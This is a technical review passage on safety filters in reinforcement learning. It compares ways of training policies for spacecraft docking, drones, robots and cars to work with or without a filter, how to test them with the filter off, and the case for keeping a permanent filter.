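Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues name two works as examples of phasing out the filter during training: *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safe Satellite Docking* (Dunlap and colleagues, 2023) and *Safe deep reinforcement learning in diesel engine emission control* (Norouzi, Shahpouri and colleagues, 2023). Norouzi, Shahpouri and colleagues report that their filter was crucial during training but had no effect on the final policy.

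The experiment behind this apparently successful phase-out had no removal schedule. In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Modeling and Control* (Norouzi Yengeje, 2022), the policy set the fuel quantity, injection timing and turbocharger of a simulated 4.5-litre engine, and a projection filter kept the predicted nitrogen oxides below 500 parts per million. One agent trained with the filter throughout and the other never had one, so the experiment compares p = 1 with p = 0.

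Both agents ended up within the limits. The unfiltered one clearly exceeded the emissions limit earlier in training, but it learned to stay within it because the reward penalized violations. It also learned faster, reaching its best reward after about 1,570 episodes, compared with 3,189 for the filtered agent. Each episode took nearly six minutes of computing, so the unfiltered agent needed 6 days and the filtered one 13. Each agent was trained only once, so the gap could be partly due to chance. Norouzi Yengeje concludes that the filter is unnecessary for training in simulation but crucial for training on the engine.

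The nearest comparison for docking comes from Hamilton and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 docking paper. They kept their filters on throughout training. In one set of two-dimensional docking runs, removing the filter cut the success rate from 92% to 34%. A removal schedule would have to prevent this kind of dependence on the filter.

### Blending instead of switching

A filter can also fade out with the danger instead of with time. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose AutoSafe, in which the machine executes a weighted average of the policy's action u and the action of a fixed safe controller:

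(1 − λ) u + λ u_safe

The weight λ is near 0 in safe states and rises towards 1 as the risk grows. Unlike a projection filter, the blend maps different proposals to different actions, so the policy keeps a usable gradient unless λ reaches 1. The blend also multiplies the exploration noise by 1 − λ, so the machine explores less where mistakes are dangerous.

Even a usable gradient may not push the policy towards safety. Cao and colleagues derive the smallest λ that keeps the probability of an unsafe action below a chosen level. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, the safe action is "stop", the noise is 0.1 m/s and the tolerance is about 2%. Under their formula, a policy that proposes 1 m/s on average gets λ = 0.58 and drives at 0.42 m/s, while one that proposes 3 m/s gets λ = 0.84 and drives at 0.47 m/s. Proposing a higher speed still makes the robot drive faster, so a task that rewards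 speed would push proposals further into the unsafe range. That does no harm in AutoSafe, where the blend is a permanent part of the policy. To make the safe controller redundant, a designer would have to add a penalty on λ or lower it during training, which brings back the unfiltered episodes.

### The price in violations

Episodes run without the filter cause safety violations, which matter little in a simulator. Carr and colleagues recorded 1,867 simulated violations when the filter was removed suddenly and 27 when it was removed gradually. An engineer with a fast simulator might accept the larger number to avoid tuning a removal schedule. On a drone or a car, even 27 violations would be expensive.

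The expected number of violations per episode is (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of episodes run with the filter and f is the share of unfiltered episodes in which the current policy commits a violation. This suggests setting p according to a violation budget instead of on a fixed schedule. If a lab can accept one violation per 100 episodes and the policy commits one in 40% of unfiltered episodes, 2.5% of episodes can run without the filter. Once f falls to 10%, the unfiltered share can rise to 10%, and once f falls to 1%, the filter can stay off. However, f is hard to measure early on, when only 25 of every 1,000 episodes are unfiltered.

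Another way to reduce real violations during training is to train the policy on imagined rollouts from a learned model, as He and colleagues do. Some real violations are still needed, because the model learns what a violation looks like from examples. The agent with the late shield still committed 1,262 violations during training, and He and colleagues call such visits to unsafe states a necessary sacrifice unless the model can be trained beforehand.

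For a policy that will run on hardware, the filter-off episodes have to come from a simulator or from a setting where a violation does little damage, such as a drone flying among obstacles that exist only in software. A policy trained this way has experienced only simulated consequences of its mistakes. If the real machine brakes later or turns wider than the simulated one, the policy will have learned to avoid the wrong states. Its first unfiltered run on the real machine is also the first test of whether it learned to avoid the right ones.

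## Experiments that compare several methods under one protocol

Most of the experiments so far tested one or two training objectives, and each used its own robot, rewards and definition of a violation. Their results therefore don't show which objective would have worked best on the same task. Hamilton and colleagues designed their 2022 study to allow that kind of comparison. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, then tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

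Attempts to reproduce earlier studies showed that their comparisons were unfair. The safe agents often started from easier states or had better-tuned settings than the ordinary ones. Without these advantages, almost all of the improvement credited to the safe methods disappeared.

### The docking task and the five training set-ups

Besides the pendulum, the tasks were 2D and 3D versions of spacecraft docking. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and docks by coming within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. On the way, at a distance of d metres, its speed in m/s must not exceed

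0.2 + 0.00205d

which is 0.46 m/s at 125 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. The task reward is 0.0125 points for every metre gained, plus 1 point for docking. The spacecraft loses 1 point if it arrives too fast, drifts more than 200 m away or exceeds its time or thrust allowance.

Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways of training:

1. No filter and no safety term in the reward.
2. No filter, but a charge for every step above the speed limit, of 0.1 points plus 0.1 for each m/s of excess.
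3. The filter alone.
4. The filter with an intervention penalty of w = 0.001 points.
5. The filter with no penalty, storing the corrected action in the training data in place of the proposed one.

The pendulum runs had no charge for violations, because breaking the limit there ended the episode.

A docking episode counts as a success if the spacecraft docks, even if it was speeding most of the way. The table therefore also gives the average number of violations per episode. It covers agents trained with PPO and a backup filter that simulates its backup controller.

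| Task | Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | No filter | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| 2D | No filter, violations charged | 91% | 93% | 1.0 |
| 2D | Filter alone | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| 2D | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D | Filter, corrected actions | 2% | 0% | 90 |
| 3D | No filter | 35% | 27% | 149 |
| 3D | No filter, violations charged | 81% | 79% | 0.9 |
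| 3D | Filter alone | 50% | 44% | 152 |
| 3D | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |
| 3D | Filter, corrected actions | 3% | 0% | 15 |

The low violation count in the last row is misleading because those episodes lasted only 15 steps, and the spacecraft was speeding on all of them.

In 2D, agents trained with the penalty still depended on the filter. They docked in 73% of tests with the filter and 46% without it, and they broke the speed limit as often as agents trained with the filter but no penalty. In 3D, the penalized agents did as well without the filter as with it.

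Ordinary training did no better than training behind a filter when agents were tested without one, so the filter-alone agents' fall from 92% to 34% may not be damage done by training behind a filter. Agents that had never had a filter docked in 27% of unfiltered tests and in 73% when a filter was added for the test. In Wang's driving experiments, training behind a filter did much more harm relative to ordinary training. The ordinary driving agents could learn from a heavy penalty for accidents, whereas nothing in the ordinary docking agents' training discouraged them from breaking the speed limit.

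### Variation between training runs

Hamilton and colleagues retrained the two unfiltered set-ups alongside each of four types of filter, so the study repeats each set-up four times in 2D. Agents penalized for violations docked in 68%, 69%, 93% and 76% of unfiltered tests. These figures vary widely even though each is an average over ten agents, so the penalty's advantage over the filter alone in 2D, 46% against 34%, could easily be chance. The violation counts varied much less, from 1.0 to 1.2 per episode across the four repetitions.

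Hamilton and colleagues cite the large standard deviations as evidence that dependence varies with the random seed, but this argument doesn't work for docking rates. When each episode either succeeds or fails, the standard deviation over all episodes depends only on the success rate. At a 34% success rate, it is 0.47, whether about a third of the agents always dock and the rest never do, or every agent docks about a third of the time.

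The penalized 2D agents averaged 148 violations per episode, with a standard deviation of 40. If even one of the ten had averaged about one violation, the standard deviation would have been at least 49. So all ten needed the filter to stay within the speed limit, and choosing a different seed from the same set would not have helped. For the agents trained with the filter alone, the standard deviation was 103, so up to three of them could have averaged about one violation.

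### The type of filter and the size of the charge

Each of the four filters either switches to a backup controller or projects the proposed action. To check whether a state is safe, it either uses a formula for the safe set or simulates the backup controller. The next table shows PPO agents trained with each filter and the intervention penalty.

| Filter | 2D docked, on / off | 2D violations, off | 3D docked, on / off | 3D violations, off |
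|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, formula | 88% / 89% | 1.2 | 94% / 93% | 1.0 |
| Backup, simulation | 73% / 46% | 148 | 89% / 92% | 1.2 |
| Projection, formula | 93% / 80% | 153 | 89% / 89% | 6.0 |
| Projection, simulation | 95% / 77% | 156 | 3% / 0% | 78 |

The 3D result in the bottom row provides no evidence about the penalty. That filter intervened at every step, and with it on, agents from three different training set-ups had identical docking rates and episode lengths, so the filter must have been controlling the spacecraft by itself.

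Hamilton and colleagues recommend the backup filter that uses a formula. They suggest that a backup filter gives the agent more room to explore because it acts only at the last moment, while a projection filter keeps steering the agent away from the boundary and produces more repetitive data.

The returns suggest another explanation, that the agents faced very different penalties. The test returns subtract 0.001 for each intervention and at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. With the formula-based backup filter on, 2D agents trained with the filter alone triggered 242 interventions per episode and averaged a return of −22.5. Interventions lowered that return by only 0.24. The spacecraft must have been above the limit on nearly every step where the filter intervened, perhaps because the filter acted slightly too late. With the simulating backup filter on, the corresponding agents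 had a return of +2.0, so they were hardly speeding.

If the speeding penalty also applied while the penalized agents trained, they lost about 0.1 points each time the formula-based backup filter intervened and only 0.001 each time the simulating filter did. Hamilton and colleagues include both penalties in their list of rewards for set-ups with penalties, but they mention only the smaller one when describing this set-up. The spacecraft earns 0.001 points by moving 8 cm towards the target and 0.1 points by moving 8 m.

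The other results fit this explanation. In all three 3D set-ups where the penalty worked, agents trained with the filter alone had been speeding even with the filter on. In 2D, agents trained with a projection filter and the penalty learned not to speed while the filter was on, but they still depended on it and triggered it about 200 times per episode, losing 0.001 points each time. So the larger deduction probably changed the agents' behavior and the smaller one did little. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

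### Charging for violations without a filter

Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a penalty for violations and no filter was most consistently among the best methods. They recommend combining the filter with a penalty only where training itself has to be safe.

The difference in penalties weakens that conclusion, because the penalty for a violation was at least 100 times the penalty for an intervention. Where the intervention penalty seems to have been combined with the larger violation penalty, the two methods performed about equally. With the formula-based backup filter, PPO agents penalized for interventions docked in 89% of unfiltered 2D tests and 93% of 3D tests. Agents penalized for violations docked in 68% to 93% of 2D tests and 79% to 89% of 3D tests. Both groups broke the speed limit about once per episode, so neither method made the filter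 fully redundant.

Flying without the filter also took longer. A spacecraft that followed the speed limit exactly from 125 m would arrive in about 310 one-second steps. The group of 2D agents that docked in 93% of unfiltered tests took 697 steps on average. Agents trained with the simulating projection filter and the penalty took 503 steps with their filter on, and docked in 95% of tests. The task reward hardly reflects this difference because it counts metres gained, not time.

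Hamilton and colleagues did not try mixing filtered and unfiltered rollouts, so their study can't rank that method against the others.

### Corrected actions and the choice of algorithm

Storing corrected actions made PPO perform very badly, as expected for an on-policy algorithm. Without the filter, these agents never docked in any of the eight docking set-ups (four filters, each in 2D and 3D). Their thrust commands had drifted far outside the intended range of −1 to 1, and with the filter on, the average correction was between 5 and 19. On the pendulum, the same method produced the only PPO agents that depended on the filter, and they lasted an average of 65 out of 200 steps without it.

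SAC, which is off-policy, worked well with corrected actions on the pendulum. All ten agents kept the pendulum within its limits in every test without the filter. SAC agents trained with the filter alone failed in one episode out of 1,000.

The pendulum is an easy test, however. In the docking task, no SAC set-up docked in more than about 4% of unfiltered tests. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards chosen with PPO in mind. They report that dependence on the filter was less common with SAC than with PPO, but an agent that never docks has no docking ability to lose. In unfiltered tests, SAC agents trained with the filter alone broke the speed limit 180 to 489 times per episode. Those penalized for violations broke it 10 to 37 times, but they almost never completed the task.

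### A benchmark with the filter always on

In their benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues compared four things an algorithm can record after an intervention: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the corrected action, or both the penalized proposal and the correction. Averaged over five algorithms on the simulated quadrotor, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. This held for a projection filter and for one that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. With their filters on, the penalized agents also outperformed the average agent trained and tested without a filter. A constant penalty was enough to improve training, but they didn't test a range of weights, and they warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning.

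Recording only the corrected actions harmed PPO. Recording both the proposed action, with a penalty, and the corrected action reduced some of that harm. On the pendulum with a projection filter, interventions fell from 76% of steps to zero for PPO with continuous actions, and from 28% to zero with discrete actions.

Only the agents trained without a filter were tested without one. Most of the filter-trained pendulum agents never triggered their filters in testing, but the filter-trained quadrotor agents often did, so the quadrotor ranking may not hold without the filter. In the docking study, the penalized 2D agents that had the highest docking rate with the filter on (95%) broke the speed limit 156 times per episode when it was off.

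One method in the benchmark could not pass a filter-off test even in principle, because it rescales the policy's output to fit the range of safe actions. The policy learns to choose a share of that range, which only the filter computes. If a robot can drive at up to 3 m/s but only speeds up to 0.5 m/s are safe, an output of "80% of maximum" becomes 0.4 m/s. Without the rescaling, the same output means 2.4 m/s.

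Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable filter already exists, which broadly agrees with Hamilton and colleagues' preference for backup filters. Small numerical errors sometimes left their projection with no valid solution, and repeated projections to the boundary left the agent with fewer and fewer safe actions.

### Newer comparisons

Direct penalties look less dependable in recent work than they did in the docking study. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose both a control input and how long to hold it. In one version, a backup filter predicted the next state and took over if that state would be unsafe. In a second version, predicting an unsafe state triggered only a penalty, with a weight that adjusted during training.

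On a simulated planar quadrotor, the penalty-only policies had a violation rate of 35.4% at their best point in training and 59% at the end. The filtered policies had no violations, but they were tested with the filter on, so this doesn't measure how safe they would have been without it. On a more complex 3D quadrotor, with SAC as the learning algorithm, the penalty-only policy had no violations either.

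Haroon and colleagues' filtered SAC policies may not have needed the filter after training. These policies never triggered it in testing on any of the three simpler systems, including the planar quadrotor. During training, each intervention had carried a 100-point penalty, far more than a policy could earn in a step. PPO did much worse than the off-policy algorithms in this study, the reverse of the docking results. Haroon and colleagues suggest that algorithms that reuse old data learn more easily from rare, large penalties. The docking rewards had suited PPO, so neither study gives a general reason to prefer one kind of algorithm.

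Gadipudi and colleagues make the most direct comparison of a penalty with distillation. In scenes with three robots and four obstacles, they kept the filter and the learning algorithm (SAC) the same and changed only the training objective. The table shows the results for robots with momentum with the filter off.

| Training | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
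| Filter alone | 98.3% | 100% |
| Filter and CBF-RL penalty | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Filter and distillation | 0% | 95.4% |

The penalty more than halved the collision rate, but most of the robots no longer reached their goals, and they rarely did with the filter on either. According to Gadipudi and colleagues, the robots fail because the penalty discourages them from approaching any obstacle or other robot, which every route through a crowded arena requires. The team tried several penalty weights before choosing one, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to be the whole problem.

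The penalty did much better in simpler scenes. With two obstacles instead of four, 99.3% of the robots reached their goals, although 22.7% of episodes still had a collision. A single robot that responded instantly to velocity commands had no collisions in 300 episodes when it sensed only its surroundings. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty removed most of the dependence on the filter in a similar setting.

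Distillation also used artificial near-collision states that the penalized robots never encountered, and some of its lead may come from those states rather than from its objective. Gadipudi and colleagues could have tested this by starting some of the penalized robots' training episodes close to a collision, but did not include such a run.

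## What a test without the filter can show, and the case for keeping the filter

The result of a filter-off test depends on where the episodes start, how the policy picks its actions and what counts as a violation. Some researchers doubt that the test is worth passing, because a policy that trains and runs with a good filter may lose no performance.

### Running the test

Each episode should run twice, with the filter on and with it off, from the same starting state and with the same random disturbances. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, pairs its episodes this way. One of its filters made 1,132 unsafe episodes safe and no safe episode unsafe. Both counts matter because a filter's corrections can also cause failures. Pairing also makes small tests more informative. If the filter changes the outcome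 of only five episodes and makes all five safe, the chance of that result would be 1 in 32 if each change were equally likely to help or harm.

The starting states should lie in the safe set, since no policy can avoid a violation from outside it. *FAITH* tested controllers for a point moving along a line from 4,096 random states, including 350 outside the safe set, and reported the two groups separately. If it had combined them, even a perfect policy would have had a violation rate of 8.5%.

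In a test without the filter's protection, the filter can still run passively, logging each correction it would have made while the machine carries out the policy's own action. The log shows how close the policy came to failing in episodes that ended well. Its counts don't match those of an active filter, because the two runs follow different paths after the first correction. If the robot near the wall always proposes 2 m/s, an active filter corrects it at every step of the episode, while a passive one logs three corrections before the robot crashes.

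Gadipudi and colleagues log the amount ν by which the policy exceeds each barrier condition, which takes less computation because it requires no optimization. In their tests with robots that respond directly to velocity commands, all 724 collisions followed a run of excesses large enough to use up the safety margin, as their theorem requires. But averaging ν over all steps can hide the few bad stretches that cause collisions. One policy trained with the CBF-RL penalty had a root-mean-square excess of 0.04 m/s and collided in 22% of episodes, while distilled policies, tested with five robots instead of three, had an excess of 0.05 m/s and collided in only 0.7%. The log should therefore keep the worst stretch of each episode.

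A policy trained with exploration noise can run on its mean action or on random samples. For the robot near the wall at w = 10, the best mean action was safe, but about four in ten sampled actions were not. The test should choose actions the same way the machine will. If the engineer has picked the safest of several saved versions, the test also needs fresh starting states, because that version may have done best partly by luck. *FAITH* chose among three late versions using one set of starting states and tested the chosen version on another.

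The test should also include conditions absent from training. Gadipudi and colleagues trained their policies with three robots. In random layouts, the policies had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but collided in 3.3% of episodes with twenty robots. A single drone could instead be tested in wind, with a heavier load or with a delayed sensor.

### Rates that cannot be compared

Some researchers, such as Cao and Borrelli, report the share of episodes that contain a violation, while others report the share of control steps, as *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If 100 episodes of 1,000 steps contain 100 violating steps, the share of steps is 0.1%, but the share of episodes can be anywhere from 1%, if all the violations fall in one episode, to 100%, if each episode has one. The share of steps makes a policy look especially safe when a crash ends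 the episode. A policy that crashes at step 500 every time has a violation on only 0.2% of its steps.

Success rates reflect both safety and the ability to complete the task. In Gadipudi and colleagues' scenes with four obstacles and three robots that respond directly to velocity commands, policies with local sensing and the CBF-RL penalty collided in only 4.7% of episodes, but none of the robots reached its goal. The share of episodes with a collision also depends on team size. It can rise with more robots even if each pair is no more likely to collide, because twenty robots form 190 pairs, while three robots form only three.

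### What a clean record proves

If a policy has a violation in a fraction f of episodes, independently each time, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%. It is 0.83% for 360 clean episodes and about 3/n for n clean episodes. If there are violations, the limit is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5% of the time.

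| Filter-off test | Violations | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, first three seeds, Cao and Borrelli | 0 of 360 | 0.8% |
| Racing, all six seeds, Cao and Borrelli | 7 of 720 | 1.8% |
| Three robots with momentum, four obstacles, Gadipudi and colleagues | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Real drones, Gadipudi and colleagues | 1 of 18 | 24% |

These limits are one-sided. The more common two-sided interval raises the limit for 7 in 720 to 2.0%.

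The first two rows show that an upper limit based on three seeds can be too low. The three seeds added later had a violation rate of 1.9%, more than twice the limit calculated from the first three. Episodes from the same trained policy tend to fail together, so 360 episodes from three policies provide less information about the method than 360 independent episodes would. A rough two-sided interval based on the six policies' separate rates has an upper limit between 2.6% and 3.1%, depending on how the seven violations were divided between the two policies that had any. This interval is also unreliable because it is based on only six policies.

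An engineer who has already chosen a policy can ignore this clustering and test that policy as many times as possible, but one who plans to train a new policy needs to account for it. If two of six policies show a violation, the share of future training runs that would produce such a policy could be anywhere from 4% to 78%. If none of three does, the share could still be as high as 63%, however many episodes each policy completes.

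Low failure rates also take a lot of testing to establish. Showing that a policy fails in fewer than one episode in 10,000 requires about 30,000 episodes without a violation. At 80 seconds each, that is four weeks of continuous driving, which is easy in simulation but hard on a real car. The result would still apply only to the conditions of the test.

### Verifying the trained network

Formal verification can cover every starting state in a region, not just a sample of them. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) verify controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. Their program starts with a box containing all the starting states, computes a larger box that must contain every state the machine could reach by the next step, splits it where it crosses cell boundaries, and repeats. If no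 box touches an unsafe state and the boxes eventually stop adding new states, the controller is safe for all time from every starting state, provided the model of the machine is right.

One controller steered a simulated car past two obstacles in 1,000 runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third step. The program then searched for safer actions, changed the controller's action in 39 cells and certified the result, all in 42 seconds. The sampled runs rarely entered several of the changed regions. Those regions may contain rare failures that sampling missed, or the boxes used to enclose the reachable states may have been larger than the true set, so a failed verification doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe.

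The method also worked on two-dimensional spacecraft docking, which took more than 850 steps of analysis. One controller was safe in only 75.9% of sampled runs. After changes to 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total, it passed, and its average reward rose slightly. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues tried further training on a cruise-control task, giving the trainer only a definition of a crash. After 200,000 more steps, none of those controllers was safe every time, even in sampled runs.

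Verification of this kind still works only for systems with few state variables. Its guarantee also assumes that the controller observes the true state, so it does not cover sensor errors. The repair also resembles a filter, since a small table overrides the original policy in the listed cells. Kresse and colleagues compare it to a sparse shield built into the controller. The machine no longer has to compute which actions are safe while it runs, but its safety still depends partly on these corrections.

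### The theorem in favor of a permanent filter

Donggeon David Oh and three colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for keeping the filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They call a filter perfect if it passes every action that keeps the machine in the largest possible safe set and replaces every other action with one that does. Under such a filter, the best achievable value in a state is the maximum, over all proposals u, of

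reward for Φ(u) + γ × (expected value of the next state after Φ(u))

Because Φ leaves safe actions unchanged and turns all others into safe ones, its outputs are exactly the safe actions. Maximizing over proposals therefore gives the same result as maximizing over safe actions. A policy that is optimal with the filter on achieves the same return as the best policy that never fails, without needing a penalty.

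The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists and never changes, that every training episode starts in the safe set, that the dynamics and rewards stay fixed, and that rewards are bounded. The learning algorithm must also converge for ordinary problems of this kind, and the same filter must stay on at deployment. The result concerns the end point of training, not how long training takes.

The barrier filter near the wall fails the first assumption. The robot can stop instantly, so driving at 2 m/s from half a metre away is safe for the next step, yet with a = 1 per second the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. With a top speed of 2 m/s, the robot needs 22 steps to come within 5 cm of the wall under this filter, compared with three under a perfect one. Raising a to 5 reduces the 22 steps to four, so much of the performance lost to a filter can come from its settings.

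Oh and colleagues could not use a perfect filter in their experiments either. Exact methods for computing one become impractical beyond about six state dimensions, and their simulated cars had 40 or 72 sensor readings. They trained a fallback controller and tried two filters based on it. One used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe, and it let some violations through. The other simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback before accepting an action, and it had no violations during training with any of five seeds. With either filter, the final returns matched or exceeded those of two methods trained without one. An approximate filter can therefore reduce performance very little in practice, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

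### Policies that learn to work with a filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to contests between two robots that both take only safe actions. In its experiments, four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulated tournaments, policies that trained and played with the same learned filter stayed safe in 90.0% of games and won 76.5%, compared with a 56.0% win rate for the next best method.

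The paper also added the same filter to the competing policies after training. In the symmetric game, this raised their safety rates by up to 22 percentage points but hardly changed how often they won. In a version with an attacker and a defender, it cut the strongest competitor's win rate from 68% to 46%. This drop supports Cao and Borrelli's complaint that a filter which intervenes often can make a machine behave very differently from how it was intended to. It also suggests that one remedy is to train with the filter rather than remove it.

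The real robot stayed safe against a human opponent in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 51%, so these trials provide little evidence of how reliable the filter is.

*FAITH* reports better safety on a different task, in which a simulated humanoid with 29 joints walks near regions it must not enter. The paper's filter is a neural network that outputs a corrected action directly. The table compares this filter with barrier filters that limit the walking speed of an ordinary policy.

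| Controller | Safe episodes | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier filter, a = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier filter, a = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Barrier filter, a = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| *FAITH* | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The learned filter kept 97% of the unfiltered return, while a barrier filter with the same safety rate kept 90%. At a = 1 the barrier filter nearly matched the learned one, with about 12 unsafe episodes in 4,096 compared with about two. When the task policy for a simulated car did not train through the filter, its return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and it was no longer safe in every test.

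These results show that a policy can perform well with a permanent filter, but not that it needs one. The unfiltered humanoid policy had no safety terms in its training, so its 80% is a poor estimate of what a policy trained to run without a filter could do. Neither paper compared its method with an intervention penalty or distillation, and neither tested its own policies with the filter removed.

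### Computation, noise and imperfect filters

How strongly computation time counts against a permanent filter depends on the type of filter. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter solves one joint problem for the whole team, which takes 0.3 ms for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty, a third of the control period. Their policy takes 0.6 ms per robot at any team size. For three robots, the filter therefore adds little computation, and its main drawback is that a central computer must collect every robot's state and proposed action. For twenty, the computation time and the need for a central computer are both substantial drawbacks. A learned filter such as *FAITH*'s avoids the optimization, and *FAITH*'s ran 18 times faster than a numerical search over about a thousand candidate actions. But a learned filter gives up the formal guarantee that might have justified keeping a filter.

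There is little evidence on either side about sensor noise. The cruise-control filters read the exact state from the simulator. *FAITH* demonstrates its humanoid on hardware but does not count failures or measure the effects of noise or delays. A fair test would train the policy on the kind of faulty readings used in the test, then give it the same faulty readings with and without the filter.

Designers can make filters less cautious without removing them. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) adjusts a filter's caution according to how confident the policy is. In preliminary tests with small race cars, the adjusted filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in the conditions it was designed for. Outside those conditions, it matched the safety of the most cautious fixed filter. The method relies on the policy being less confident when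 it is in danger, so a policy that is confident but wrong would make the filter less cautious.

An imperfect filter can still be worth keeping if it prevents more failures than it causes. The contest robots' filter reduced the risk of rule-breaking but did not eliminate it, as the robots still broke the rules in a tenth of simulated games with the filter on. A paired test counts the failures a filter prevents and the failures it causes on a particular machine.

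### Keeping the filter as a fallback

An engineer can also train a policy to rarely need its filter and still leave the filter on. For Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone at w = 10, leaving the filter on prevented violations without lowering average reward. Haroon and colleagues describe their backup filter as a safety floor at deployment.

The probability of a failure with this arrangement is

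(probability that the policy alone would fail) × (probability that the filter misses that failure)

leaving aside any failures the filter causes itself. If the policy alone would fail in 1% of episodes and the filter misses one failure in 20, the combined rate is 0.05%. The second factor has to come from the episodes in which the policy fails, and a filter may do worse in those than it does on average. If a faulty range sensor makes the policy drive at the wall, a filter that reads the same sensor will probably approve. A separate sensor for the filter would help more in that case than a better policy would.

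Rare interventions can also save computation. The robot can check the barrier conditions at every step, which takes little computation, and solve the optimization problem only when a proposed action fails the check. If this happens on one step in 1,000, the average computation spent on optimization is close to zero. The onboard computer must still be fast enough to find a correction within a single control period, so the engineer cannot install a slower one. A team of robots would also still have to share their states and proposed actions for the joint check, unless each robot checks its own half of every condition.

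A fallback that seldom acts gets little testing in normal use. Engineers can test it separately by feeding it deliberately bad proposals, including when the system starts close to the edge of the safe set. They can also track how often it intervenes after deployment. A sudden rise would suggest that the machine has met conditions its policy was not trained for, possibly before anything has gone wrong.
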